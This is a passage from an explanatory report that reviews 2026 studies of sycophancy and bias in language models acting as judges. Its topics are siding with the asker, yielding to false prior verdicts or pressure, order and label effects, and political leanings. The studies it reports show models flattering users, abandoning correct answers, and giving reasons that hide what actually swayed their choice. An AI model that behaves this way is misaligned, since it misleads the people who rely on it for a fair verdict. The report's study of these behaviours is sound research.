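Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions and protected the user's self-image. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, SmolLM3, rose from 41% to 77% on the self-image test while learning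 from example conversations.

The example answers therefore seem to be a larger cause than the preferences, at least in small models. Human approval may still contribute indirectly, because many example answers come from other chatbots and may reflect those chatbots' own preference training.

The asker's name seems to matter little. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer someone labelled "John" instead of "user". The model was about as sycophantic towards people whose names were not used in that training as it was towards John. So a false name probably wouldn't help the critic get a neutral verdict, but hiding who wrote the summary might.

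### Changing only whose side it is

If the columnist and the critic each describe their quarrel in their own words, a model may give them different verdicts because the descriptions differ. A clean test has to keep every word the same and change only which side is the asker's. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 60 disputes about matters such as shared property, work, inheritance and child custody. For each dispute, they had two paragraphs that told the same facts, one from each party's point of view. In one, two roommates disagree about whether to wash the dishes right after dinner or leave them to soak overnight.

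Each prompt contained both paragraphs in full, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side". The model had to pick a side by answering "You" or "Them". Each party was "me" in half the prompts and came first in half of them, which made 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts. Christian and Mazor averaged over the two orders so that position bias would not affect the result.

They measured the models' leanings in logits. Before it writes a word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The difference between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 0 means that the words are equally likely, and a difference of 2.2 means that the first is about nine times as likely as the second. For each dispute, the researchers calculated

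shift = (support for party A when A is "me") − (support for party A when A is "them")

where "support" is the logit of the answer that sides with A minus the logit of the other answer. A model that ignored the labels would have a shift of 0.

The average shift towards the asker was 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial one. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced, and the label has an equal effect in both directions, a shift of 9.34 would raise A's chance of winning from about 1% to about 99%. The same shift might not change the verdict in a lopsided dispute, so these averages don't show how many verdicts the labels reversed.

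Qwen leaned towards the asker in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the other party in a minority of them. Christian and Mazor point out that these errors don't cancel out, because a person who loses unfairly gains nothing from someone else's unfair win.

The answer words are a weak point in the design. The asker's side was always "You", so a model biased toward writing "You" rather than "Them" would look sycophantic. But a fixed bias toward one word would have shifted the answers by about the same amount in every dispute, and GPT-4.1's shifts varied widely.

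### Instructions and blinded copies

Christian and Mazor next tried three instructions. The first told the model not to be sycophantic or biased in the asker's favour. The second told it to ignore that one party was the asker, and the third told it to answer as if it didn't know which party that was. Qwen still favoured the asker by more than 11 logits with every instruction. GPT-4.1 still favoured the asker with the second and third, by between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. With the first, it overcorrected and favoured the other party (a shift of −5.94). Someone who adds "don't just agree with me" to a prompt may therefore get a harsher verdict rather than a more accurate one.

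Blinding reduced the bias much more than any of the instructions did, but did not eliminate it. The researchers gave each dispute to a fresh copy of the same model, with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", so that the copy couldn't tell who was asking and favour that person. They then showed its verdict to the original model, which knew who was asking, and asked for a final answer. Qwen followed the blinded copy 94% of the time when the copy sided with the asker and 89% when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 83% and 76%.

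Christian and Mazor's conclusion that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic" seems too strong. A model that gave some weight to the copy's verdict and some to the label would follow the copy more often when the two agreed, whether or not it "knew" it was being unfair. Still, a blinded verdict evidently loses some of its value when it passes through a model that knows who is asking.

Models also seem to have trouble disregarding information they have already read. In a companion experiment on race and gender, GPT-4.1 read about a decision, such as whether to approve someone's loan, and then read a version of the same text without the person's race or gender. The prompt told it to consider only the second version. Its answers differed from those of a copy that saw only the second version by an average of 7.25 logits, compared with 3.85 when it answered the original. A critic who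 has typed "I wrote this summary" probably can't undo the effect later in the same conversation.

Sycophancy might be weaker when a model judges a summary than when it takes sides in a dispute, because it can check the summary against the source. A dispute over how long dishes may soak has no such source. On a borderline summary such as "She opposes rent control", sycophancy could be just as strong. Researchers could test this with the same method, by showing a model the column and the summary and changing only which of the two the asker claims to have written. No one seems to have published that test.

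### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old by late-2026 standards. Syco-bench, a public benchmark, has two tests that resemble Christian and Mazor's. One measures how much a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, and the other measures how much it favours an idea when the prompt says it is the user's. Models differ substantially on both tests.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models judged each conflict twice, once in the original poster's words and once in a version told by the other party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether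 she was wrong to go out. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both parties they were not in the wrong. DeepSeek did this for 82.3% of the conflicts through the programming interface for developers, but for 43% in the public chat interface.

This test is looser than Christian and Mazor's, because the wording changes along with the asker and the model receives only one account at a time. Even an impartial reader might clear each person after reading only that person's account. But the wording was the same in the chat and programming interfaces, so it can't explain the gap between their results. The chat interfaces were generally more sycophantic than the programming ones on the study's other measures, such as softening criticism and accepting the asker's framing. Most research uses programming interfaces, so it may understate how much chatbots flatter ordinary users.

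The kind of conflict may also matter. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared models' replies to real conflicts and found that they validated people more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 were generally in the middle. Some models also validated people in work conflicts, particularly those who described the other party as unreasonable, as people in a dispute often do.

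Models can also favour a user by being vague. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's posts with the models' replies to users. When a model partly agreed with a post in its independent judgment, its reply often agreed completely or took no position. So when a critic gets a noncommittal answer, the model may still have found something wrong with the summary.

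### Political identity and stated opinion

Askers can reveal their sympathies without claiming to have written any of the texts. They may mention that they are conservative, or complain about rent control before pasting the texts in. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these two signals separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*.

In the study, GPT-4.1 wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on a policy, and 13 models commented on them. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, some included a first-person argument for one position, and the rest did both or neither. Three model judges scored the comments from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

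All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but models that responded more to one signal tended to respond less to the other (rank correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 4.6 points between right-leaning and left-leaning identities, and by 10.3 points between right-leaning and left-leaning opinions. For Kimi K2.5, the gap between identities was 15.8 points, but a stated opinion moved it 5.2 points away from the user's view, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed its response to identity.

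When the user's stated identity conflicted with the position they argued for, the model's comments sometimes shifted toward the identity. Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right when the prompt described the user as a "Committed Conservative" but the user argued for a left-leaning position.

The judges also recorded how often a comment left out one side's facts or arguments. This happened in 9% of comments when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had the user's identity, 28% when it had the user's opinion and 39% when it had both. This may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants a summary checked, because a model that leaves the other side's facts out of its own writing may also fail to detect when a summary omits them.

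The prompt wording and the scoring may have affected the size of these shifts. The prompts with an identity described the task as writing an analysis for a user with that background, which a model could reasonably take as a request to tailor its comments. The scores are approximate, since the judges' average correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 responses.

### What the chatbot remembers

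Many chatbots keep notes on their users or can read earlier conversations, so they may know an asker's views before the question is asked. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave models ten requests for personal advice, based on Reddit posts by people who other users said had behaved badly. They counted how often a reply failed to suggest that the asker had done anything wrong.

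Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short "memory profile" of the student drawn from that history. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
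| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile had more effect than the full history. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Llama's sycophancy also rose by 15 points when the background was unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student, so a long conversation alone may make some models more agreeable.

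In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Conversation history made no significant difference overall, but when a model could infer a student's views accurately, the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. So even if a critic leaves "I" and "my" out of a prompt, a chatbot that has inferred their politics from earlier questions may give a slanted answer.

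### When the model hears only the asker's account

The person asking also chooses what to tell the model. In a dispute, they may describe what the opponent said instead of quoting it, and a model that relies on the description can give a wrong verdict without favouring either side.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) tested 26 models on a similar problem in law. For each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts, one as the client believes them and one as the court found them. The model had up to ten turns to question a simulated client, who answered from the client's version, and then wrote a legal memo. A panel of model judges compared the memo with the court's version.

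The best model, GPT-5.5, mentioned 84% of the facts but handled only 58% of them correctly. Handling a fact correctly could mean correcting the client's belief or pointing out that nobody had proved it. The model's overall score for legal reasoning was 0.562 out of 1.

In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in its memo, but it handled only 10% of the facts correctly. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first finding out whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus. Checking whether the memo was faithful to the client's account would have missed this mistake, because it was in the account.

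Other models assumed missing facts in the client's favour. In a case about a photograph published online, a reluctant client gave short, evasive answers about whether the picture had been masked and where the report that used it came from. Kimi K2.6 treated the person in the photograph as identifiable and the report as fabricated, though it had established neither. Models generally did worse with reluctant or deferential clients than with clients who challenged them.

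Zhang, Shi and colleagues call this behaviour legal sycophancy, but their scores don't distinguish it from poor legal reasoning. Each case has only one client, so the results don't show whether the model would have believed the other party just as readily. The result still applies when someone asking for a verdict paraphrases an opponent, because the model may base its whole verdict on the paraphrase.

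### Favouritism or ordinary persuasion?

A model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may be treating the disagreement as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explains much sycophancy about facts. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source, such as an expert.

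The models yielded to credible sources much more often than to the user. When a source and the user backed different wrong answers, the models tended to follow the source. They behaved much the same whether the prompt said that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would, which is surprising if they were trying to please the user. But they yielded to the user more often than to a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim.

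This account doesn't fit Christian and Mazor's experiment well. Both parties had stated their case in full, and the label "mine" gave no further reason to believe either. A model that responded only to evidence should have shifted very little. Shapira and colleagues limit their argument to facts, and found no consistent evidence that the same internal mechanism produces excessive praise of a user's work or approval of a user's conduct. Approving a summary because the asker wrote it is closer to those two behaviors than to accepting a false claim.

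Their results do show a drawback to making models resist their users. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, so Opus 5's resistance partly consisted of rejecting good corrections. Prompts that warned the models against sycophancy made them less willing to accept suggestions from credible sources too. Disabling 1,000 of the internal weights that supported sycophancy had the same effect in two small open models.

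A model judge should revise its verdict when an objection is correct, for example if the columnist points out that a summary dropped the word "short" and it did.

### Measuring how easily a model gives way

Researchers often measure sycophancy with a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026) warn in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this rate includes both justified corrections and cases where the model gives in to pressure, as well as answers the model would have changed if simply asked again. They therefore replayed the same conversations with and without the objection, using eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and measured the difference.

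In one set of conversations, the models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. The user then sometimes stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence and sometimes expressed only mild doubt about the model's answer. The table gives the extra share of answers that four of the models changed, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User expresses mild doubt |
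|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Which model looks most sycophantic depends on how the user objects. The two kinds of objection produced almost unrelated rankings of the ten models in the main comparison.

Because arithmetic problems have correct answers, the researchers could use them to separate good changes from bad ones, which a flip rate alone cannot do. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

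Models were also much easier to sway on close questions. Huang and Zhang first asked for each moral verdict 21 times. Stating the opposite verdict then moved a model about 40 points more where its answers had been divided than where they had all agreed. The effect on Sonnet 5 averaged 25.5 points but reached 92 points on the ten stories where its answers were most divided. Opus 5 didn't move even on close questions.

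If summaries behave like these stories, an asker could get many models to change their verdict on a borderline summary like "She opposes rent control" much more easily than on "She puts developers before tenants". People in a dispute are also most likely to argue about borderline summaries, so a low average flip rate is weak evidence of how a model will handle them.

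## Does the verdict change with order, wording or labels?

A critic who hides that they wrote a summary must still choose which text to paste first, how to phrase the question and what to call each text. These choices can change a model's verdict, even though they don't affect whether the summary is fair.

### Which text comes first

Position bias can affect several kinds of question about a summary. A user may show the model two summaries of the columnist's view on rent control and ask which is fairer. Or the user may paste in a statement from the columnist and one from her critic, and ask who describes the other more accurately. The prompt may also contain a single summary, an argument that it is fair and an argument that it isn't. In each case, a biased model would give a different answer if the two summaries, statements or arguments swapped places.

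To measure the bias, a tester has the model judge every pair in both orders. Suppose that a model does this for 100 pairs of summaries:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same summary wins in both orders | 70 |
| Whichever summary comes first wins | 24 |
| Whichever summary comes second wins | 6 |

The model's consistency is 70%, and its net bias towards first place is 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points. Counting all 200 verdicts gives the same gap. Each of the 70 consistent pairs produces one win for first place and one for second. The 24 pairs in which first place won both times add 48 wins for first place, and the 6 in which second place won both times add 12 for second. First place therefore wins 118 times (59%) and second place 82 times (41%).

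A tester needs both the net pull and the number of pairs with inconsistent verdicts. If the model had picked whichever summary came first in 15 pairs and whichever came second in another 15, the net pull would be zero, but its verdicts would still have been inconsistent on 30 pairs.

Some contradictions may be due to chance, because a model can change its answer when it gets exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore calculate

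excess = (share of verdicts that change after the swap) − (share that change on repetition)

If repeating the invented prompts changed 5 of the 100 winners, the excess would be 30 − 5 = 25 points.

Across 439 pairs of answers to users' questions, the excess was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points for GPT-4o, both older models. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was at most 6 points.

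Models from 2025 fall in between. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) moved the better of two answers from first place to second in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 25.4% for Kimi K2, 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures include any verdicts that would have changed on a repeat run with the answers in the same order.

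*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on a task closer to weighing arguments for and against a summary. Each model judged the same item with two opposing arguments, shown in both orders. The study averages the results of this test with those of two others, which repeated the prompt unchanged or added random characters to it. On average, only 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

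On average, order is therefore a fairly small problem for current chatbots, but it may matter more when two summaries are almost equally good. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheap judges that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. All eight had a position bias, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Across most of the study's tests of irrelevant details, the models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had originally given a probability below 60%, and 3% of those to which they had given more than 90%. Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels position bias, because each text then appears once in each position.

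### Loaded words and one-sided arguments

People can call the same policy "rent control", "tenant protection" or "price-fixing". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes the political position a model expresses. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics, such as abortion and gun control, with versions of the questions for the United States, Britain and Australia.

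The baseline questions came from national election surveys. In one set of variations, the researchers changed only contested terms, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". In another, they added a premise, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. In a third, they kept the original question but added a description of the user, using 2,700 invented biographies. The models answered on a five-point scale. In the tests of terms and premises, they also answered in free text, and three of the ten models then scored those answers.

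Every model's answers shifted towards the side the wording favoured. Answers to opposing versions differed by an average of 0.74 points when only the terms changed and 1.14 points when the premises did. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three commercial ones. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of comparisons on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

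Answers also varied with the user's stated ideology. Those given to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

The result for premises is hard to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, models agreed or disagreed with separate statements from each side, so a model that tends to agree with any statement would look easily swayed. The result for terms is easier to interpret because only the term in the question changed, although "illegal immigrants" isn't an exact synonym for "undocumented migrants".

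The free-text results also depend on the three model judges. To check them, members of the research team rated 200 responses from the open-weight models. Their consensus ratings correlated with the judges' median score at 0.85, were within one point of it for 95.0% of responses, and were on the same side for 80.5%. That is good enough to measure average shifts, and each judge's scores, taken alone, showed the same direction of effect throughout. Reversals are measured less reliably, because misplacing a fifth of the responses can create or hide many of them. The free-text reversal rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge. The check didn't cover the commercial models' responses, on which the three judges agreed least.

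These models were stating positions, not judging summaries, but a summary can contain loaded words too. If the columnist wrote "rent control" and her critic's summary changes it to "price-fixing", a model judge should count the change as a fault. But the word might also bias the model's view of her position and make the summary seem more accurate.

People can also slant a prompt by giving only one side's arguments. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five open-weight models about 30 historical, political and religious controversies, first without arguments and then with three to seven short arguments for one side. When the arguments came in a single paragraph, the share of topics on which the model answered "yes" rose from 13% to 60% for gpt-oss-120b and from 10% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement with the favoured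 side did not fall in any version of the test.

Arguments borrowed from other topics swayed the models less, so the models were responding at least partly to the arguments' content. A reasonable person who heard only one side might also be swayed. But a user who lists three reasons why a summary is unfair, and none why it is fair, will probably get a harsher verdict than a user who gives no reasons at all.

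Leading questions had a less obvious effect. Some of Cisneros-Velarde's prompts stated a view and added "Right?" When the models had to answer these with "yes" or "no", all five avoided taking a side on any topic before they saw any arguments. This uniformity may reflect the prompt's format rather than caution. When the allowed answers were "I agree" and "I disagree", one-sided arguments again persuaded the models on some topics.

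### Earlier verdicts and objections

A question can include someone else's verdict, as in "My editor says this is a straw man. Is it?" In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how such a verdict affects four models that grade the work of AI agents. The models could inspect the results themselves, for instance by running code or querying a database. They graded each piece of work first without a hint and then with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

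The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of work. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall figure was 18%. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10%.

In one case, the judge confirmed with and without the note that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but failed the work when the note was present. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge similarly stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. These shares are uncertain because a panel of three models, including one of the two Claude judges, classified the reversals. A judge that can compare a summary with its source might also find the evidence and then ignore it.

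In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that a fault was present swayed the model much more than one asking it to check for that fault. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", as did a claim from an expert compared with one from an earlier model judge. "Check whether this is a straw man" is therefore probably a safer prompt than "My editor says this is a straw man."

Brown and colleagues also tried warning Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Anyone who wants an independent opinion can avoid this trade-off by leaving out the earlier verdict.

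*Jagged Judges* tested whether models change their verdicts when challenged. Nine models judged, for example, whether a text was toxic, whether AI had written it, and whether an answer to a political question was evasive. They then faced up to ten rounds of scripted objections, which expressed mild doubt, gave counterarguments, appealed to experts or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. These objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts. When another model wrote a new argument for each round, 62% to 91% changed.

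Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts when the prompt was repeated, trivially altered or reordered, but 44% under sustained pressure. Getting the same verdict repeatedly therefore doesn't show that the model would keep it if someone objected.

The researchers chose difficult items, which made the models look less stable. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the model that adapted its arguments changed verdicts about as often. No human judges took the same test.

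Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted objections, and 70% under adaptive ones, were from right to wrong. A judge that is right 60% of the time and reverses verdicts at random would also make 60% of its reversals from right to wrong, so this isn't evidence that pressure works better against right answers.

### Unbalanced examples

A prompt may include a few example summaries with verdicts to show the model what counts as fair. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that the mix of verdicts in the examples can affect a model's judgments. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. They gave it four examples each time and varied how many had the verdict "Yes". The table shows the share of answers it accepted on two benchmarks, with 200 answers from each.

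| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One "Yes", three "No" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two "Yes", two "No" (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three "Yes", one "No" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts on the same answers | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate. On NExT-QA, it accepted 66 answers that the human verdicts rejected, and rejected only 7 that they accepted. An imbalance towards "No" examples had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "Yes", so extra "Yes" examples reinforced the tendency while extra "No" examples had to overcome it.

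This evidence is limited and comes from one small, fairly old model. Only one set of examples had three "Yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. With a single example, a "Yes" again led to more acceptance than a "No", by 5 and 7 points, which suggests the verdicts were at least part of the cause. Showing a chatbot three fair summaries and one unfair one could therefore make it too lenient, though a stronger model may be less affected.

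### Labels and the reasons a judge gives

A text's stated source can affect whether a model chooses it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two explanations or two short stories, with 100 pairs of each. They labelled each text, then swapped the labels while keeping the texts in the same order. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

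| Label favoured over the other | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Written in 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

With only 100 pairs, the smallest differences could easily be chance, but all of them are in the same direction. Some of the preferences are defensible, because an expert's explanation is more likely to be correct than a stranger's, and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. A judge that has both a summary and its source has much less reason to rely on a label, because it can check the summary against the source.

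The models also had to give a short reason for each choice. They never mentioned a label, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. Often this was accurate enough, since the model would have chosen the same text anyway. But when swapping the labels changed the winner, the reason omitted the label's effect. Users therefore can't rule out that a label influenced the verdict by reading the model's explanation. False earlier verdicts were easier to detect in Brown and colleagues' experiment, because a judge's written reasoning often contradicted its final answer.

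*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how labels affect judgments of paired summaries, the task closest to the one in this report. Most of its tests compared two paraphrases by the same model, so neither deserved to win. The five judges were small, older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for a direct verdict, they almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. When they had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases.

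Writing notes first also made the verdicts more stable. After the researchers replaced false labels with true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts, but only 5% to 22% of those based on notes. True labels shifted direct verdicts towards the summary they were supposed to favour, but false labels didn't shift them the other way, which is harder to explain. The study gives no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence for taking notes first than for any particular label effect.

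### When a model wrote the summary

A chatbot asked whether its own summary of an opponent's position is fair may show *self-preference*, a model judge's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. Marioriyad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found this tendency and linked it to models' ability to recognise their own output.

The preference for texts labelled "human" can coexist with self-preference. A model may favour its own style when texts are unlabelled, and still mark a text down when a label attributes it to a language model. Telling a chatbot that its summary is AI-generated might therefore offset some self-preference, or it might just add a second bias.

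Real differences in quality make self-preference hard to measure. In a study by Tapwal and colleagues, the judges often preferred summaries by language models to those by older software, which copies sentences from the source. The researchers attribute this largely to better writing and coverage rather than favouritism.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to their own arguments. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it was shown an argument against that answer that it had written in an earlier session, on instruction. When they weren't told this, the models gave up the right answer in 48.7% of cases on average. Telling them they had written the argument raised that average by 7.1 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.5 to 18.7 points across the seven models.

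Without such a label, models don't consistently find their own arguments more convincing. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its own verdicts when it argued against them, and 47% of those from other companies' models. Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of those from other companies' models. Neither experiment involved summaries, so they don't show how generously a chatbot would judge a summary it had written. Asking a different company's model is a sensible precaution, although it won't remove weaknesses that the models share.

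### Older and newer models

Zhou and colleagues describe the effects of position, length and attractive formatting as persistent problems, but the newest models they tested date from 2025. Lukassen and colleagues' results for 2026 models suggest that some of these effects have since shrunk or reversed. Position bias dropped, and while GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding, all five newer models tended to reject the better answer when the researchers padded it.

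Newer models also seem much less swayed by claims about popularity. In JudgeBiasBench, a statement that most people preferred the worse answer overturned 43.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts and 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Lukassen and colleagues found no clear bias of this kind in any of their five 2026 models, where "clear" meant more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Attributing a worse answer to a famous model did not clearly make those models favour it either.

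This seems to conflict with *Jagged Judges*, where the most effective opening objection was a claim that three reviewers disagreed. Timing may explain the difference, because that claim came after the model's verdict and directly contradicted it. The items in *Jagged Judges* were also harder, and its models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were older than Lukassen's. Brown and colleagues also used older models, so the newest chatbots may be better at resisting a false earlier verdict than the ones they tested.

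Emotional tone and invented citations still affect verdicts as much as before. Lukassen and colleagues had answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the 2026 models often rejected the better answer as a result. Across the tests of tone and padding, the five models' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. The models also tended to reject a better answer that came with a made-up citation.

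Some of these rejections may be correct. The emotional versions may have been less clear, and some of the citations were implausible enough to justify suspicion. Tone can also affect whether a summary is fair. The columnist's two sentences are calm, so a summary that made her sound furious would misrepresent her even if every claim in it had support. But a judge that reacts to tone may also wrongly mark accurate claims as false because the summary sounds angry, so tone and faithfulness should get separate verdicts.

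## Do a model's own opinions affect its verdict?

A model may favour one side of a dispute even when the prompt doesn't reveal the asker's view. Most chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questions, but that doesn't mean they treat right-wing positions unfairly. A left-leaning model may not rate left-wing arguments higher. Even if it does, it may spot a distorted summary of a right-wing argument as reliably as a distorted summary of any other argument. Researchers have studied models' political leanings a great deal, their ratings of arguments much less, and their judgments of summaries hardly at all.

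### How models answer political questions

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each. One of them, the Political Compass, scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. It placed 96.3% of the models in the libertarian-left quarter. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) briefly surveys earlier audits and reports similar results. In 2025, for example, Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements and found that all the models were left of centre.

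These answers may depend on how someone asks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites evidence that political test scores shift substantially with the response format. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models the questionnaires with ten differently worded introductions. On the five axes they highlight, the choice of model explained 90% to 98% of the variation in scores, and the introduction less than 2%. But they kept the questions and the multiple-choice format the same, so a model might still answer differently in ordinary conversation.

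Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues and found that, in disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models may also reverse a political stance after reading arguments against it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which used politicians' social media posts, found that neither greater size nor extra training to follow instructions made models uniformly more consistent.

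Questionnaires written for people may also measure something different in models. In Sakhawat's data, the Political Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's scale for attitudes to authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with its scale for cultural progressivism. A model that scores as "libertarian" may therefore give answers that are progressive about culture but not especially suspicious of state power.

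So most models do lean left on these questionnaires, but that doesn't mean they bring a fixed set of convictions to every task.

### Do models favour arguments they agree with?

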